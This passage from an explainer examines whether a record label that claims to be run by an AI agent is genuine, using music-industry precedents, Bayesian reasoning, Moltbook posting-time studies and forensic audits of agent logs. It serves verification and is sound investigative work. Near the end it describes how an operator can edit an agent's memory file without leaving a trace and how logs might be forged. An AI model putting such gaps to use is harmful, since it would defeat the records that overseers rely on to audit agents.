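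Tidal, a smaller service, has paid no royalties since 15 July on music it identifies as wholly AI-generated. In 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*, Tidal defines this as a song in which generative AI made every component. A track with one verse written by a person would fall outside that definition, but Tidal relies on detection tools, and analysing sound can't show who wrote the words. An operator who had written CWA's lyrics would therefore have a financial reason to say so.

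The European Union's AI Act also imposes transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August (PPC Land, 2026). Among other things, they require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An email that discloses this at the start would probably meet that requirement.

In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, a co-founder of the company behind the song generator HeartMuLa, argues that musicians' claims that people made their songs mean little if nobody can check them. As these claims become more valuable, more people have a reason to make them falsely. Zhu thinks artists should make the claim on the distributor's upload form, where a false statement breaks a contract and can lead to the artist losing their account. Zhu has a business interest in AI music and is probably too dismissive of detectors, but the same incentive applies to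 the opposite claim, "no humans", which brought Clanker Records its publicity.

An upload form with penalties would still cover only the music. Spotify's credits list roles like lyrics, vocals, instruments and production, but have no entry for the person who paid for the song generator or approved the press email. If Ryan Caplinger of RyRy Records and an unsupervised agent each generated an album from start to finish, both albums would carry the same "AI-Generated" label. The distributor's identity and tax records would be more likely to show the difference, but those are private.

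## How to tell an AI-run label from a hoax

Reporters can't normally see a distributor's identity and tax records, so they have to judge Clanker Records by what it sends them and what it puts online. At least four explanations fit what they have seen so far:

- No person was involved, even at set-up. A program started the label, paid for it and ran it.
- An agent ran the label alone after a person had set it up.
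- People ran the label and used AI tools for much of the work, but kept themselves out of the publicity.
- People wrote as an AI, for a joke or for attention, and no agent was running anything.

It is hard to believe that no human even set up the label, because somebody has to pay for the computing. The other explanations are all plausible, but the boundaries between them are unclear, since a person who approves a single email is already involved in running the label.

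An AI-run label can also be a joke. Someone who finds a robot N.W.A funny could tell an agent to release its album, then let the agent write to Music Ally unaided. Simpson's "pair of geeks having a laugh" would then have started an AI-run label. Asking whether Clanker Records is a hoax therefore confuses whether somebody was joking with whether anybody intervened. The "operational" half of the email's claim depends on whether anybody intervened.

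### Three earlier claims

In August 2022 Capitol Records signed FN Meka, a "robot rapper" with more than 10 million followers on TikTok. The software behind the act analysed well-known songs and recommended lyrical content, chords, melodies and tempos, according to *AI-generated rapper FN Meka inks major record label deal*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A person still had to supply the voice. The first single also featured the rapper Gunna and had two human producers. *Capitol Records forced to drop its artificial-intelligence-created rapper after just one week* (Hearing, 2022) also calls the act "artificial-intelligence-powered", and both phrases suggest that the software did more than it did.

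Lawyers were writing publicly about the need for a human voice at the time, but "AI rapper" made a much better headline than "rapper who uses software to suggest chords". A reporter who hears that an artist or a label "is AI" should ask who or what did each job.

Capitol dropped FN Meka within two weeks of the single's release, after critics accused the act of perpetuating racist stereotypes. Anyone who feared a similar reaction to an N.W.A parody built on a robot slur would have good reason to stay anonymous, whether or not they used an AI agent.

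Endel's software did make music, but its publicity misdescribed the deal. Endel is an app that generates background sound for sleeping, relaxing or concentrating, using data such as the weather and the listener's heart rate. In March 2019 a press release announced it as the "first-ever algorithm to sign [a] major label deal", with Warner Music. The Verge's *Warner Music signed an algorithm to a record deal* corrected the story a week later, though its headline repeated the claim. Slashdot's *Warner Music Signs Record Deal With an Algorithm* quotes the article as saying the press release "wasn't exactly right". Okayplayer's *Warner Music Signed an Algorithm to a Distribution Deal* describes the deal as an agreement to distribute music, with 20 albums due that year. A person or company must have made the agreement, and asking whose name was on it would have cleared this up.

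The Velvet Sundown affair is the most useful precedent because reporters were misled when they thought they were checking the story. The band released two albums on Spotify in June 2025, and listeners soon suspected that the music was AI-generated. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon, who had nothing to do with the band, noticed that it had no presence on social media. Blunt Magazine reports that he took an unrelated X account he had created in March and made it look like the band's.

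Journalists then approached him. Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* describes how he gave them a made-up Gmail address, posted pictures of the band he had made with ChatGPT, and gave telephone interviews to the *Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone*. He told the two publications very different stories. *Rolling Stone* published an exclusive in which the band's "spokesperson" admitted to using Suno, and Louder's *It's marketing. It's trolling. Is that wrong?* said this confirmed the fakery.

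Frelon confessed on 3 July. The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025) quotes him saying he wanted to expose "numerous and large gaps in the verification process" that most journalists use. Two publications are too few to support a claim about most journalists, and Frelon is not a neutral witness, but there were real gaps in this case. Reporters relied on an account that only looked official, then checked it using contact details from the same source. The band added a link on its Spotify page to its actual X account, according to Stereogum, but people kept believing Frelon's account because it was older and more active.

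Frelon's false confession was also fairly close to the truth. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* quotes the band describing itself as a synthetic project "guided by human creative direction". Someone with no inside knowledge can still guess right, so reporters should check a confession as carefully as a denial. Even Frelon's later statements need care, because he tagged a subsequent post as "satire", according to Press Gazette's *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*.

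Someone who claims to run Clanker Records could be an impostor, as Frelon was with the Velvet Sundown. A reporter can easily check by asking them to put an agreed phrase on the label's website or to send a message from the address first used to contact Music Ally. Frelon, who had no control over the band's Spotify page, would have failed a similar test.

### Weighing what Clanker Records has shown

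Evidence helps distinguish an AI-run label from a hoax only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Most of what Clanker Records has shown is about equally likely under both.

An agent instructed to find press coverage could easily introduce itself as the email's sender did, but a person posing as an agent would write the same thing, with little effort. The email is slight evidence against the possibility that people are running an ordinary label with AI tools, because founders like Ryan Caplinger usually want the credit.

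The name Clankers With Attitude is no more helpful. An operator could have put the pun in the agent's instructions, and it would then appear whether or not the agent worked alone.

The CAPTCHA joke is perhaps slightly more likely to have come from a person. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of agents on Moltbook, points out that agents can now defeat every type of CAPTCHA in recent evaluations. An agent that solved this one would presumably have landed on the same rude page as Music Ally. The page was therefore useless as a filter and only worked as a joke on journalists, which is what a prankster would want. But an agent told to be funny could have come up with it too.

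Knowing how long Music Ally waited for the preview link would be more useful. A reply within seconds in the middle of the night would suggest automation, though not necessarily an agent. Nobody has published the times of the messages.

A countdown takes a few lines of code and fits every explanation equally well. A copy of the album might be better evidence, but none has turned up. Thirteen finished tracks are more than a prankster needs to fool a journalist, so a copy would count modestly against the idea that people only wrote some emails and built a website. It wouldn't help show whether people or an AI agent made the album, because people with a song generator could have made it in an afternoon.

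The label's long silence does little to show whether it is a hoax. Pranksters often own up. Frelon did so about a day after his interview appeared, and *Introducing Hoverborg*, in Remember the Lightning, recounts how the man behind another band that didn't exist confessed before the writer published an interview with it. Nobody has owned up to Clanker Records in seven months, which is some evidence against a hoax. But someone who really had got an agent to run a label alone would have a remarkable demonstration to show off, and companies such as Andon Labs publish the results of much messier trials.

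### An example with odds

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this kind of reasoning:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The figures in this example are illustrative and aren't estimates about Clanker Records. Suppose a reporter starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that an agent ran the label alone, then gets an email that is equally likely whether or not that is true. The fraction in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. Ten more emails of the same kind wouldn't change the odds either.

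Suppose the label hands over a log of everything the agent did, and such a log is ten times more likely if the agent worked alone than if it didn't. The odds that it worked alone become 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%.

The factor of ten would be right if, for example, half of the operators with an unsupervised agent could supply a convincing log and only 5% of everyone else could. But a log is weaker evidence the easier it is to forge, and language models are very good at writing text files. If 25% of the others could produce a convincing fake, such a log would be only twice as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds would then be 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%.

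The email, the pun, the CAPTCHA page, the countdown and the album aren't independent evidence, because anyone who had decided to present a label as AI-run would naturally produce all five. After the first item, the others add very little. It's easy to miss this and count the same evidence several times. Suppose the reporter thinks each item is 1.5 times as likely if an agent worked alone. Multiplying all five gives a factor of about 7.6, which would mistakenly raise the probability from 20% to roughly two in three.

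### What posting times can reveal

Posting times may be better evidence than wording, because people who fake a message don't always think about its timing. Agents on Moltbook usually wake on a schedule to check the site. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li of Tsinghua University reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will prompt an agent to post whenever it suits them. Li measured the difference with the coefficient of variation:

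coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent makes five posts with gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.09. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the coefficient is 1.3. Li treated agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and agents with one above 1.0 as human-influenced.

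The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts that Li required. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as somewhere in between. Li also searched the posts for promotional phrases and similar signs of human involvement, but found no significant link between these signs and the timing, so a post's wording did little to predict how its author would be classified.

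Li had no agents whose true status was known, so relied on a shutdown of Moltbook, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation. But elsewhere in the paper Li writes that schedule-driven agents resumed before human operators did, which is hard to reconcile with the first account. Li also puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. A quick return mainly shows that an agent had an attentive owner, not that the owner was telling it what to post.

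Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that irregular timing can be mechanical. They looked at the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. By their measure, 99 were irregular, yet the busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These agents worked in rapid bursts and then paused, which raises the coefficient. Their study counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they make it risky to treat irregular timing as a sign of a person.

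The share of human-influenced agents also depends heavily on the test. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, tried two on the same 10,659 agents. Li's rule flagged 20.1% as human-influenced, far below Li's own figure. Part of the reason may be that these agents had made only about four posts each, so many had too few gaps to measure. The other test looked for four signs of a human routine:

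- few posts overnight
- a silence of more than 12 hours
- very uneven activity from hour to hour
- posts almost entirely at weekends

Luo and colleagues flagged the 8.8% of agents that showed at least three of these signs. They defined "overnight" as midnight to 8 a.m. on the American east coast. That is 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Tokyo, so a Japanese owner who wrote every post by hand during those hours would not have triggered the first sign.

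Lewis argues that regular posting times can settle whether an account is automated, but irregular times are only evidence that a person is involved. An agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, its owner closed a laptop, or its account ran out of credit. Lewis therefore looked for behaviour that no person could keep up. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. But regular or superhuman timing only shows that a program did the posting. The program could still be following a person's detailed instructions, and anyone can schedule their own writing to appear every four hours.

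None of this can be applied to the emails from Clanker Records. Only two are known, the announcement and the reply with the preview link, and the time between them is unknown. If the label had a Moltbook account, its posts there could be tested.

The timing of reviews could help show whether one person controls the label's reviewers. Li found four accounts that had written about a third of the comments in the data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggested that a single operator ran them. If the agents that reviewed CWA's album all posted within seconds of each other, one person might be running them all with a script.

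### Checks a reporter could make

Better evidence would have to come from the label's own systems, from the companies it paid, or from a test under someone else's control.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Complete action logs | What the agent did, and which messages from a person came first | Anything a person did outside the agent's software |
| Model and payment records | That a model was running at the times in the logs, and who paid | Who made or approved a decision |
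| A named account holder | Who set up the accounts and answers for them | Whether that person intervened later |
| An unannounced live task | That the label can respond quickly with AI | Who or what made the album in May |
| An independent observer | Whether the agent can release an album without help | Whether it did so the first time |

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied what such logs contain. They installed OpenClaw on a test computer, copied its disk after each action and compared the copies. OpenClaw kept a timestamped transcript of every message from the user, every tool the agent called and every result. It also recorded scheduled runs, the model in use and the number of tokens.

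An investigator could use these files to trace the origin of the email to Music Ally. Gruber and Hilgert's four categories of action are easy to apply to a label. If the operator wrote "email Music Ally", the action was directly instructed. If the operator wrote "get some press", the agent derived the action from a vague instruction. If nobody mentioned the press, the agent acted autonomously. If the records are inconclusive, the action is indeterminate. The transcript could also show whether CWA was the operator's idea or the agent's.

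But OpenClaw doesn't log changes that a person makes outside the agent's tools. An operator could open the agent's memory file in a text editor, type "the band is called Clankers With Attitude", and leave nothing in the transcript. Investigators can compare the transcript with a separate runtime log, and an action that appears only in the runtime log suggests that someone edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours. If Clanker Records used OpenClaw, which isn't known, this comparison has been impossible since May unless somebody kept a copy.

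An investigator also could not determine whether the label is a hoax by running the agent again. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request could leave different traces each time, even under fixed conditions.

Model and payment records are harder to fake because another company holds them. If the transcript contains 1,000 calls to a model on 5 May, the model provider's bill for that day should roughly match. A forger would have to invent the transcript and also pay for a matching amount of computing. Bills from a song generator and a web host would help date the album and the website. A label that ran open-weight models on its own computer would have fewer bills, so their absence wouldn't be evidence of a hoax.

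The easiest evidence to request is the account holder's name, which distributors already ask for. A name would rule out the possibility that nobody was involved in the set-up, but it would barely help distinguish between the remaining explanations. An unsupervised agent, a label using AI tools and a prank would all have a person's name on the account.

A reporter could set the label a live task by writing at four in the morning to ask for a new CWA song about a broken dishwasher, with a cover, on the label's website within fifteen minutes. This would test several of the label's jobs at once. Someone awake with a chatbot and a song generator might manage it once, so the reporter should repeat the test at random times over a week or two. Success would show that much of the label's work is automatic, but failure would be weaker evidence against the claim, since agents can pause for hours or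 break down. Neither result would show whether a person had been choosing the songs and approving the emails in May.

The strongest evidence would come from an independent observer who put the agent on a computer the operator couldn't reach, changed all the passwords, published the starting instructions and recorded everything until the next album came out. The observer would also have to avoid helping the agent, which is difficult in practice. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes for a week, but had to restart some sessions by hand because of technical limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that most of its agents' seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, who might notice a failure, restart a job or tell an agent to check its email. The agents also tended to ask for detailed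 instructions even after being told to act alone.

An operator who twice restarted a crashed program might sincerely but wrongly say that the agent had worked alone, because restarting a program doesn't feel like running a record label.

### Why "nobody" is so hard to prove

A single message in the transcript, such as "use the second version of the title track", is enough to prove that somebody intervened. To prove that nobody intervened, an investigator has to account for every action and every way a person could have influenced the agent, from the first song to the release.

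Checking a random sample of an agent's actions can easily miss a rare human approval. If an agent took 1,000 actions to release an album and a person approved one of them, an investigator who examined 100 would have a 90% chance of missing it. Examining 950 would still leave a 5% chance. These figures assume that the approval was recorded, but an operator who wanted to hide it could have given it by editing a file, which the records might not show.

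A reporter can still ask for the label's transcripts and bills, which might reveal that a person was involved. But ruling that out would require someone to have watched the computer in May, and no one did. To make the "no humans" claim believable, the operator would have had to hand over the passwords and arrange for an observer before the agent wrote its first song.
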